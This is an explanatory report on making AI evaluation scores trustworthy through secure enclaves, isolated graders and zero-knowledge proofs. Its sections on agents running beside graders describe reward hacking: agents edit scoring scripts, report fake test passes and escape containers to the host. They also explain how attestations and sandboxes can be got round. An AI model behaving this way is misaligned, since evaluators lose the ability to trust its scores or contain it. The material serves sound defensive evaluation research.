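Most of the 48-fold difference comes from the prototype having to run the model on a CPU instead of a GPU. Using the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as using the plain CPU, mainly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large. The host needs some processor cores for itself, so a larger machine was necessary to give the enclave four. With four cores, the model ran only about 10% slower inside the enclave than outside it.

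If the 1,000-question benchmark used 500 tokens per question, the prototype would take just over three days and cost $29, while the GPU would take about 41 minutes and cost 60 cents. An auditor could accept the prototype's speed and cost for a short test run once a year. But an agent that used a million tokens on a single task would take the enclave more than six days.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times. Rajore and colleagues had already measured a much smaller overhead by timing four models on an H100 with its confidential mode off and on, averaging ten samples each. For Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the time per sample rose from 0.05298 to 0.05354 seconds, an increase of 1%. For the much smaller BERT-Base it rose by about 18%, perhaps because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of very short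 runs. Ten samples are few, and the comparison covers time rather than rental prices, but it suggests that the Nitro prototype's high cost does not carry over to models that fit on a single confidential GPU.

Rajore and colleagues also tested secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a result without either seeing the other's data. It requires no enclave, but Llama2-7B took 12.3 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, and the two machines exchanged roughly 39 gigabytes per sample. The system they used, EzPC, also assumes that both parties run the agreed code faithfully. EzPC can keep the auditor's questions secret from a developer that follows the protocol, but a developer willing to falsify its score could also depart from the protocol.

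### A rehearsal with GPT-2

These experiments took place within single research teams. An actual audit involves two organisations with their own lawyers, firewalls and secrets. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (as UK AISI was then called) tried one out with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, as a stand-in for confidential questions.

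Each organisation kept its file on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher could download the mocks, write the evaluation code and test it without seeing either real file. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code before their servers sent the real files, encrypted, to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined SEV-SNP with an H100. The enclave returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

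The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The enclave took 71 seconds of this to receive the files, run the model and deliver the results. The participants spent the other 27 minutes writing the evaluation together and approving it. The organisers attribute the 71 seconds to immature software. They did not measure how much the enclave slowed the run, but cite a published figure of under 5%.

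The times give a first idea of the human effort involved, but little idea of the computing power needed, because the model and dataset were so small. The participants found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and asked for something simpler, like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website. The researcher could also see GPT-2's complete architecture, which would be a problem in real evaluations because a developer would want to hide the architecture of a proprietary model.

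### Gemini in an enclave

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced evaluations in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which were designed to elicit help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other hazards. The other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), used its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context.

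The evaluations ran on Google's cloud with OpenMined's software, which coordinated the uploads and approvals. Trask and colleagues call the method double-blind because the evaluator does not see the weights and the developer does not see the prompts. They say the party that launches and pays for the enclave gains no extra power except the ability to switch it off.

The parties may want to hide code as well as data. Google's software for running the model contains trade secrets, but if the evaluator can't read it, the evaluator can't be sure it doesn't send the prompts back to Google. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list contains elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and leaves out anything that can reach the network. A program in the enclave checks the hidden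 code against the list and attests to the result.

In the Gemini evaluation, this only partly worked. Google's software relied on proprietary components, and rewriting them with functions from open-source libraries would have been too much work for the project. As a result, some code was neither inspected nor listed. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

Trask and colleagues do not report a score, the number of prompts or how long the runs took. They cite a 2023 NVIDIA article for their estimate that the computing overhead is less than 5%, and report no measurement of their own. Rajore and colleagues' timings for a 7-billion-parameter model make that estimate plausible, but they come from a different model and different software. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which is consistent with the 27 minutes that people spent on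 five rows of data in 2024.

### Secret prompts and trustworthy scores

The 2026 evaluations provide better evidence about secrecy than about the integrity of a score. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. That claim rests on the design of the system, the hardware and the code that AVERI could not inspect. Trask and colleagues describe no attempt to break the protection, but a large developer and two outside evaluators found it good enough to risk assets they would not normally share.

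If the prompts stayed secret, AVERI can use them again, and the scores will be more trustworthy because Google can't train its next model on the prompts.

In the AVERI evaluation, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them outside the enclave. An attestation could show at most which software had produced the outputs, so readers would have to rely on AVERI's count of how many were harmful. This may be enough for a reader who trusts AVERI and doubts Google. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol offers stronger verification because the enclave runs the grader and signs the result.

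The uninspected code also matters more for integrity than for secrecy, because code that can't reach the network can't leak a prompt but can still change an answer. For example, a hidden function built entirely from permitted array operations could switch to a more cautious set of weights whenever a prompt mentions weapons. Nothing suggests that Google did this. To rule it out, an outsider would need to read the code and have a way to check that the weights in the enclave are the ones used to serve Google's customers. Trask and colleagues describe no such check, but Schnabl and colleagues built one into their protocol.

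These gaps matter more because Google both operated the cloud and owned the model under test. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud operator and the hardware maker collude against its user. That argument is less reassuring here because Google, as the model's owner, had an interest in the result. Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips, were independent, but Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues plan to revisit that arrangement but do not discuss Google's interest in the result. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

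The 2024 rehearsal separated the roles better. Anthropic's stand-in model ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided attestation services. Schnabl and colleagues suggest going further by running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. A reader could then rely on whichever maker they trust, and a forger would have to break every system to make all the results agree. But each enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one could leak both. Evaluators who care most about the score might accept this risk, but a developer mainly worried about theft of its weights probably would not.

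Secret questions also make it harder to judge a benchmark's quality, because the public can't check for ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. Rajore and colleagues propose a spot check. The benchmark's owner publishes a commitment to each question and its answer. An auditor then picks some of them at random, and the owner opens those commitments. If fewer than 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that 100 random picks are all sound is at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

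The owner could still show the auditor a good benchmark and evaluate the model on a bad one. To prevent this, the enclave can check the questions it receives against the same commitments before it runs the test. The drawback of the spot check is that it reveals 100 secret questions to the auditor, which is a tenth of a 1,000-question benchmark.

### Joining attested steps together

A customer usually needs more than one attestation to answer a question. Suppose a customer wants to know whether the chatbot it pays for passed a safety audit. One enclave has attested that it compressed the full model into a smaller one with the hash a19f. Another has attested that model a19f scored 74% on a question file with the hash 50cc, and the benchmark's publisher has signed a certificate for 50cc. The enclave that runs the chatbot attests that model a19f generated today's answer. The customer can link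 these statements because the hashes match. Duddu et al. and Chantasantitam et al. both designed their attestations so that verifiers can chain them this way.

The chain depends on every program that produced a link. Someone must have reviewed the compression code, the audit code and the chatbot's server, and matched each to its code measurement. In the systems described so far, each team wrote its own protocol for a particular combination of parties and secrets, so a new kind of audit would require repeating much of the design and checking.

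*Cove* (2026) is a framework that aims to avoid the repetition. Its building blocks are attested computations, which developers and auditors can combine into audits with several stages and parties. Examples include a benchmark whose questions stay secret and a model whose answers to users come with an attestation of its capabilities. The *Cove* team ran a confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel TDX and published the code. If auditors could approve a building block once and reuse it in many audits, they might save some of the review time that held up the earlier pilots. They would still have to review whatever is new in each audit, including the developer's own software for running its model.

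In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will use OpenMined's software to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards.

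## What if the scored agent runs beside the grader?

Most of the enclave trials so far scored models that only answered prompts. An agent also runs commands, writes programs and changes files, so it needs a machine to work on. A developer hosting the evaluation might put the agent and the grader in the same enclave to keep both out of the administrator's reach, but the enclave would then not protect the grader from the agent.

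An enclave's hardware keeps the host out but does not separate the programs inside. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that confidential virtual machines have no built-in sandbox, so a compromised agent can reach whatever runs next to it. The guest operating system, which runs inside the virtual machine, still has user accounts and file permissions, but an agent can attack these from within. *The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) warns that whoever takes over the guest operating system can create and run any code. An agent with that control could change the count of passed tests in memory, and the processor would still encrypt that memory.

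### Code that changes after the measurement

The attestation report would not reveal the change, because the code measurement covers only the software that the enclave loaded at launch. In the remote-login example from Trask and colleagues, if an administrator logged in and rewrote the code, a regulator that then asked for another report would get the same launch measurement as before.

The measurement does show that the image includes a login service, so the regulator can refuse it in advance. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes two versions of the operating system that Trask and colleagues used to test Gemini. The production version has no remote access. The debug version, for trials with harmless data, allows remote login and gives the operator full control. Google labels its supported production images, for example as "STABLE", and leaves debug images unlabelled, so a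 verifier can tell them apart. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, warned that people who configure a verifier may not realise how important the label is. If they don't check it, software on a debug image could gain access to protected resources.

An agent doesn't need a login service, because it starts inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if such a model altered its harness, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This is hard to reconcile with their own remote-login example. Stopping the run would require a program in the enclave that keeps remeasuring the harness and that the agent can't interfere with.

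### Recording what happens after launch

Intel's TDX can record some later events in its four run-time measurement registers, which software can extend after launch. In *tsm-mr*, a set of changes to the Linux kernel, Xing gives the example of adding the hash of a container image (a packaged program) just before running it. An evaluation harness could record the agent's software in the same way. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can also automatically hash kernel extensions before they run, according to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023). On AMD's machines, a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in many computers, can hold the record.

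These registers show that a program started, but not what happened to it afterward. A grader whose recorded hash is correct could later have a falsified count in its memory. The registers also depend on the software that adds entries to them. An agent that took over the guest operating system could stop adding entries, although it couldn't erase those made before the takeover.

Agents also write new programs as they work. If the kernel recorded every program, the registers would end with a different value after each run, and the regulator would have no expected value to compare it with. The regulator would need the full list of events and would have to judge code that nobody had seen before. Run-time registers are therefore much better suited to the harness and grader, which are the same in every run.

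A read-only disk can protect the grader's files. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes virtual machines that keep a hash tree over every block of the system disk, so the machine detects a changed block when it reads it. The agent could still attack the copy of the grader in memory.

### An unmeasured agent in a measured wrapper

Proof-of-Guardrail, a system from Jin and colleagues, deliberately loads the agent into the enclave after the measurement. It is meant to let a developer prove that a public safety filter checked its agent's answers, without publishing the agent. The enclave first loads and measures a public wrapper program that contains the filter. The wrapper then loads the private agent, passes its inputs and outputs through the filter, and requests an attestation for each answer. The agent can stay secret because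 the measurement covers only the wrapper.

Jin and colleagues tried this by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS enclave, from which it called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. The filters and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than outside an enclave, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one, mainly because the enclave had to hold the whole system in memory.

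If the wrapper had a flaw that let the agent run commands in the enclave, the agent could bypass the filter, and users would still receive a genuine attestation with the expected measurement. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose that the wrapper accept only prompts and similar text that can't execute. Their tampering trials did not include an agent attacking the wrapper from inside.

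Their remedy is harder to apply to an evaluation, because running commands is often the skill under test. The evaluator could accept only a prompt and weights from the developer and supply the tools itself. But the model would still use those tools to write and run code, so the evaluator has to decide where that code can run.

### Where to put the agent

There are three basic layouts:

| Layout | What the agent can write to | What the attestation covers |
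|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader together in one enclave | Its own files, and also the tests, grader and score unless the guest operating system prevents it | The software as loaded, but not later changes |
| Agent in a sandbox inside the grader's enclave | Its sandbox, and the rest of the enclave if the sandbox fails | The grader and sandbox as loaded, and the agent's files if the harness measures them |
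| Agent and grader in separate environments | Its own environment and the work it hands in | The grader's environment if it is an enclave, and the agent's environment if that is one too |

Many benchmarks already grade in the agent's environment, without an enclave. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) reports that Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, runs its tests in the agent's container. UK AISI's Inspect runs its scorers outside the sandbox, but a scorer that has to execute the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked. If an evaluator moved such a benchmark unchanged into a confidential virtual machine, the administrator could no longer interfere, but the agent could interfere as much as before. *Claw-Eval* (2026) adds the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read the answers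 while it works. The scripts still run on a system that the agent has modified.

A sandbox, such as the one in Schnabl and colleagues' audit protocol, gives the grader some protection within a shared enclave. How much depends on how the sandbox works. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) found that some software sandboxes for enclaves had gaps in their checks, which could have let a malicious program take over the enclave. Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues, instead uses AMD hardware that can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels. A trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents runs below it, and the agents run at the lowest. The processor checks access to each page of memory, so an agent can't write to the levels above. Omega hosts agents as a cloud service and doesn't grade them, but a grader could run at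 one of the higher levels.

Omega measures each agent before it starts and assumes that the agent behaves accordingly afterward. Bodea and colleagues chose a shared virtual machine partly because starting a separate one for each agent took about 18 seconds. Wang and colleagues use the same privilege levels to build small enclaves inside a confidential virtual machine. Their security doesn't depend on the guest operating system, so a grader in one of these enclaves should be safe even if the agent took over that system.

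### Handing in the work

When the agent and the grader run in separate environments, the grader receives only the agent's finished work. The grader can read a text file, but it usually has to run a program to grade it, which brings the agent's code into the grader's environment. A fresh container is not enough to solve this. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grading of Terminal-Bench tasks to a clean container but still decided the result where the agent's code ran. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

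Houlamy and colleagues' framework, SplitBench, therefore also separates running the tests from judging the results. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which takes every second letter, returns "ace". When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed onto a fresh, offline copy of the original system. A small program runs the modified language on the test expressions and returns the output. A trusted program called the Oracle keeps the expected value "ace" elsewhere and compares the output with it.

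The agent's code can take over the test environment and report that every test passed, but the Oracle ignores that report and checks the values. The code first receives the test expressions during grading, so in a well-designed test it has to solve the task to produce the right values. However, SplitBench accepts the reported outcome for many regression tests, which check that old features still work, because converting thousands of them by hand would take a lot of work.

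SplitBench uses ordinary containers. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation from two confidential virtual machines. One holds the agent, and the other holds a supervisor that enforces rules on file and network access and keeps a log. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own, so everything it sends or stores passes through the supervisor's machine. Even if the agent took over its own operating system, it couldn't rewrite the rules or the log as long as the hardware and the supervisor's software weren't compromised. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation can't prove that measured software stays uncompromised. Their design reduces that risk for the supervisor because the agent's code never runs on the supervisor's machine.

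Airlock is still a prototype on a development board, and it required changes to the firmware of Arm's enclave technology. Versions for AMD and Intel chips would need cooperation from AMD and Intel. Data transfer between the agent and the supervisor was 51% to 70% slower than when both ran in one virtual machine. That would matter little for an agent that submits a few source files.

### Trials with an external grader

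Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested how much it helps to keep the grader out of an agent's reach. Agents had to improve three machine-learning programs, which predicted credit risk, classified small images and judged whether sentences were positive or negative. They could edit every file in their workspace, including the script that computed the score. Atinafu and Cohen compared four sets of access rules, using scripted agents that always tried to cheat and unscripted agents with a general instruction to improve the score. The two language models they used gave the same rates:

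| Access rules | Scripted agents changed the score | Scripted agents used test data in training | Unscripted agents changed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring with an external copy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unscripted agents never tried to use the test data in training. For each model and set of rules, the scripted rates come from 120 runs and the unscripted rates from 240.

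The 50% rate is hard to interpret. Atinafu and Cohen report only a combined rate for two types of unscripted agent, each with half of the runs. If one type edited the scoring script every time and the other never did, the combined rate would be 50% for both models. Their definition of an attempt also includes any edit to the scoring script, whatever its purpose. The figure shows that some agents tamper without being told to, but not how often a typical agent would.

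The zeros for score tampering follow from the design, because Atinafu and Cohen replaced the agent's reported score with the trusted score from the external copy, so the agent's edits could not affect the result. Scoring this way lengthened the median run by 25% to 31% with unscripted agents. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%.

Both models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and the Qwen model with 7 billion, are far smaller than those developers now use as agents. Atinafu and Cohen also left out attempts to break through the operating system, which could compromise an external copy of the grader on the same machine.

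Houlamy and colleagues tested SplitBench against a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. They had converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks, and SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts. They then told Claude to get a pass without solving the task. Claude's safeguards stopped some attempts, but it completed 307, and 64 of those passed, none through a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 47 cases the benchmark's own tests were too weak, which isolation cannot fix, and in 12 the model used answers that were already public. Three submissions produced the expected results without the required implementation, and two exploited errors in the task conversion.

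The instructions told Claude not to escape its container or attack the host machine, so this trial didn't test operating-system escapes either. Houlamy and colleagues describe such an escape in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents used a known Linux kernel flaw to get out of a container and gain full control of the host.

### Who owns the host?

An evaluator that owns the host can usually rely on ordinary separation between the agent and the grader. It knows what software it installed, so it doesn't need an attestation. SplitBench runs its Oracle directly on the host, which is reasonable when the evaluator administers the host. If an agent might escape a container, the evaluator can use virtual machines or put the grader on a second computer.

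Abdollahi and colleagues argue for confidential virtual machines even here, because an agent that escaped to the host still couldn't read or alter the supervisor's memory. That would be an advantage over ordinary virtual machines on one computer. But they tested only whether their prototype worked and how fast it was, not how well it resisted attack. Running the agent and the supervisor on separate computers would also give much of the same protection with ordinary hardware.

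If the developer owns the host, SplitBench's separation keeps the agent from changing the Oracle's verdict, but the developer's administrator could still change it. The Oracle then needs its own enclave, and its signed result should include a hash of the submitted work. The regulator could then check which work earned the score, but not who did it, so the developer could submit code that its engineers had written.

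To rule this out, the agent also needs an enclave, separate from the grader's, that signs the submission together with the hash of the model. The developer must not be able to send in a solution while the agent is working. Airlock's arrangement would help, because a supervisor that the regulator has checked could control everything that enters the agent's machine.

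## How can a proof show that a score was computed correctly?

Unlike every arrangement described so far, a proof of computation doesn't require a tamper-proof chip, so the developer can run the model and produce the certificate on any machine.

### Writing the score as a formula

Let *W* be the model's weights and *f*(*x*; *W*) the model's answer to a question *x*. The grader *g* compares an answer with the reference answer *y* and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before the test, the developer commits to the weights by publishing their hash *c*. Afterwards it claims to know weights *W* for which

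H(*W*) = *c* and (1/*N*) · Σ *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *W*), *y*ᵢ) = *S*,

where the sum runs over all *N* questions. In the 1,000-question example, the developer claims that *S* is 0.82, although the committed weights give 0.74. Everything in the formula except *W* can be public. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call this verifiable testing, and distinguish it from proving a single answer or proving how a model was trained.

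The proof has to show that the developer *knows* weights that match the hash and produce the score, not only that such weights exist. A hash is much shorter than a file of weights, so a huge number of possible files share each hash. One of them might well answer 820 questions correctly, even though nobody could find it. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) makes the same point about a hashed password. Someone logging in has to show that they know the password, because showing that some matching password exists proves nothing about them.

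A useful proof system for this claim has four properties, including completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that a developer with a true claim can always produce a certificate that passes the check. *Soundness* means that a developer with a false claim has a negligible chance of passing, whatever it tries. Thaler reserves the word "proof" for systems that are sound even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. In an "argument", passing certificates for false claims may exist, but finding one would take an unrealistic amount of computation, such as the amount needed to break a hash function. Most systems that let developers hide a model's weights are arguments, although people usually call them proofs.

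*Succinctness* means that the certificate is much shorter than the computation. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) produced certificates of about 6 to 7.5 kilobytes for image classifiers that perform millions of operations. *Zero knowledge* means that the certificate reveals nothing about the weights beyond what can be learned from public information, which can still be a lot. If the answers are public, a competitor can train a copycat model on them, and South and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates reveal the model's general architecture.

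### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices. The obvious way to check a product is to multiply the matrices again, but Freivalds published a much cheaper method in 1977. Suppose

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The product of *A* and *B* is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the developer claims that it is *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The regulator picks a random vector *v* and compares *C*·*v* with *A*·(*B*·*v*), without ever having to work out *A*·*B*.

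With *v* = (1, 1), *B*·*v* is (11, 15) and *A*·(*B*·*v*) is (41, 93). But *C*·*v* is (41, 94), so the regulator has found the error. With *v* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the regulator misses the error, because the wrong number is in the column that *v* multiplies by zero.

To find how often this happens, let *D* = *C* − *A*·*B*. The false product passes only if *D*·*v* is zero. Here *D* = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], so *D*·*v* = (0, *v*₂), and the regulator misses the error whenever *v*₂ = 0. If the regulator sets each entry of *v* to 0 or 1 by flipping a coin, it misses the error half the time.

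The same bound applies to any false product. *D* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in some column *j*. The entry of *D*·*v* in the same row as *d* equals *d*·*v*ⱼ plus a remainder that depends only on the other entries of *v*. Whatever the remainder is, at most one value of *v*ⱼ can make the sum zero. If *v*ⱼ is a random bit, the regulator therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and 40 independent checks reduce this bound to 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

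A single check is enough if the regulator chooses from more numbers. These numbers usually form a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. At most one of the *p* possible values of *v*ⱼ gives zero, so the error probability is at most 1/*p*. For *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in two billion billion. The prime has to be large enough that two different matrix entries can't become equal modulo *p*.

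Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million. One check therefore uses about 1,365 times fewer multiplications, while 40 checks with random bits would use about 34 times fewer.

The regulator must choose *v* after the developer has fixed *C*. A developer that expected the vector (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of *C* and still pass the check.

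Freivalds' check alone can't show that the 82% score was computed correctly. The regulator would need the matrices that contain the secret weights, and the developer would have to send the result of every multiplication for every question. The check also doesn't cover the grading or the steps between the multiplications.

### Checking a sum in two rounds

The sum-check protocol, devised by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, lets a regulator check a sum that has too many terms to add up directly. It is widely useful because every entry of a matrix product is a sum, and so is a score.

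For example, the developer might claim that the values of the polynomial *q*(*u*, *v*) = 2*u* + *uv* + 3 add up to 17 over every combination of *u* and *v* being 0 or 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101. This is true, because the four values are 3, 3, 5 and 6. The regulator could easily add up four values, but a polynomial with 40 variables would have about a trillion.

In the first round, the developer leaves *u* open as *X* and adds up over *v* only:

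*q*(*X*, 0) + *q*(*X*, 1) = (2*X* + 3) + (3*X* + 3) = 5*X* + 6.

The developer sends this polynomial to the regulator, which checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 11, add up to the claimed total of 17. The regulator then picks a random number, say 4, and substitutes it for *X*, which gives 26. The developer now has to show that *q*(4, 0) + *q*(4, 1) = 26, a sum with half as many terms.

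In the second round, the developer sends *q*(4, *X*) = 11 + 4*X*. The values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 15, which add up to 26 as required. The regulator picks another random number, say 7, substitutes it for *X*, and gets 39. No variables are left, so it evaluates the original polynomial once: *q*(4, 7) = 8 + 28 + 3 = 39. The numbers match, so the regulator accepts the sum.

The table compares this with a developer that claims a sum of 18.

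| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 17 | 18 |
| First message | 5*X* + 6 | 6*X* + 6 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 11 = 17 | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Value at the challenge 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Second message | 11 + 4*X* | 11 + 8*X* |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 11 + 15 = 26 | 11 + 19 = 30 |
| Value at the challenge 7 | 39 | 67 |
| Regulator's own value of *q*(4, 7) | 39 | 39 |

The false first message must differ from 5*X* + 6, because the values of 5*X* + 6 at 0 and 1 don't add up to 18. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, which here is *X* = 0, so the developer would escape in the first round only if the challenge was 0. Otherwise it starts the second round with another false claim and again needs a lucky challenge. Its total chance of success is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

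Thaler gives the general bound. For a polynomial with *k* variables and degree at most *d* in each, a false sum passes with probability at most *kd* divided by the size of the field. Practical systems use fields of 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ elements. With 40 variables of degree 2, the probability is at most 80/2¹²⁸. The regulator goes through 40 short rounds and evaluates the polynomial once, instead of a trillion times.

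### Working down through a layered circuit

Running a model takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones. To apply sum-check to the whole calculation, the developer first expresses it as an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers in a finite field. In a layered circuit, every gate takes its inputs from the layer below. The questions and weights enter at the bottom and the result comes out at the top.

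The protocol represents the values in a layer with one polynomial. Suppose a layer has two gates, numbered 0 and 1, with the values 4 and 7. The line 4 + 3*X* gives these values at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1, and it also has a value at every other point, such as 34 at *X* = 10. If the developer changes the second gate's value to 8, the line becomes 4 + 4*X*, which differs from the true line everywhere except at *X* = 0. A larger layer needs one variable for each binary digit of the gate's number, but changing a single gate's value still changes the polynomial at almost every point.

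The regulator can therefore detect one wrong gate among millions by checking the layer's polynomial at one random point. Thaler warns against confusing this with checking the arithmetic of one random gate, which would almost always miss the error.

The regulator doesn't have the values of the inner layers, so it needs a way to check them indirectly. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, connects each layer to the one below with a sum. If *V* is the polynomial for one layer and *V*′ the polynomial for the layer below, then

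*V*(*z*) = Σ [ add(*z*, *b*, *c*) · (*V*′(*b*) + *V*′(*c*)) + mult(*z*, *b*, *c*) · *V*′(*b*) · *V*′(*c*) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of gates *b* and *c* in the lower layer. For a gate *z*, the function "add" equals 1 if *z* adds the values of *b* and *c*, and 0 otherwise. "Mult" does the same for multiplication. So only one term is nonzero, and it equals the gate's value. Both functions are also extended to polynomials, so the formula holds at random points too.

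The protocol starts with the developer's claimed output and works down:

1. The regulator picks a random point *z* and works out what *V*(*z*) should be if the claimed output is right.
2. The two sides run sum-check on the formula. At the end, the regulator needs *V*′ at two random points, and the developer supplies both values.
3. To avoid checking two values separately, the developer sends the values of *V*′ along the straight line through the two points, as a polynomial in one variable. The regulator checks that it agrees with both supplied values and picks a random point on the line.
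4. The regulator now has a claim about *V*′ at a single point, and the process repeats one layer further down.

If the lower layer has about a million gates (2²⁰), there are 2⁴⁰ pairs, or about a trillion, and sum-check takes 40 rounds with three field elements in each. The developer doesn't have to go through every pair either, because it can skip pairs that no gate connects.

If the output is false, the developer must make a false claim about the next layer, unless the regulator's random challenge happens to miss the error. At the input layer, the regulator checks the last claim against the inputs. The regulator must also evaluate "add" and "mult" at random points, which is quick for circuits with a repetitive structure. Peng and colleagues report that many proof systems for neural networks use sum-check or GKR because these networks are also built in layers.

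### Secret weights and a certificate anyone can check

The weights are among the inputs at the bottom of the circuit, so the regulator couldn't make the last comparison without seeing them. Sum-check also doesn't hide anything by itself. The first message in the example, 5*X* + 6, reveals something about *q*, and the first message in a real proof would reveal something about the weights. Developers of proof systems solve the problem by combining sum-check with cryptographic commitments, according to ZKProof (2020), the website of an initiative to standardise zero-knowledge proofs.

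With a polynomial commitment, the developer publishes a short string that fixes a polynomial encoding the weights. The regulator picks a point, and the developer returns the polynomial's value there with a short proof that the value agrees with the commitment. The regulator can then finish the check without receiving the weights. The developer also has to hide its intermediate messages, for example by committing to them or masking them with random polynomials.

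The transcript of the protocol so far would convince only the regulator that took part, because an outsider couldn't rule out that the regulator had told the developer the challenges in advance. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the regulator's part in the protocol by having the developer obtain each challenge by hashing everything it has sent up to that point. The developer can't predict the hash before it chooses a message, and anyone can later recompute the challenges and check the whole transcript.

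This change lets a dishonest developer try as many times as its computing power allows. In the example with 101 field elements, it could keep altering its false message until the hash produced a lucky challenge, after about a hundred tries. With 2¹²⁸ elements, the search would take too long to be practical.

The result is a *SNARK*, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means the developer sends a single message, and "of knowledge" means the developer must know the secret weights. A zk-SNARK is also zero-knowledge.

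Kang et al. and South et al. both used a proof system called Halo2. The developer writes all the intermediate values into a large grid and proves that they satisfy a set of equations, rather than going through the circuit layer by layer. For instance, in a row with cells *a*, *b* and *c*, the equation *a*·*b* − *c* = 0 enforces a multiplication. Halo2 turns each column of the grid into a polynomial and tests the equations at random points. Like sum-check, it relies on the fact that different polynomials of low degree agree at few points.

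### Turning a neural network into a circuit

A finite field contains only whole numbers, but a neural network's weights are usually fractions. Kang and colleagues started with image classifiers that store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, together with an offset and a scale. With an offset of 128 and a scale of 0.02, the stored number 150 stands for (150 − 128) × 0.02 = 0.44. They then replaced each scale with a ratio of two whole numbers, here 1/50. This *fixed-point* arithmetic slightly reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

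Division by 50 is still awkward, because ordinary division with rounding doesn't exist in a finite field. But the circuit only has to check a result that the developer supplies. To show that 1,234 divided by 50 rounds down to 24, the developer can supply the quotient, 24, and the remainder, 34. The circuit checks that 50 × 24 + 34 = 1,234 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 49.

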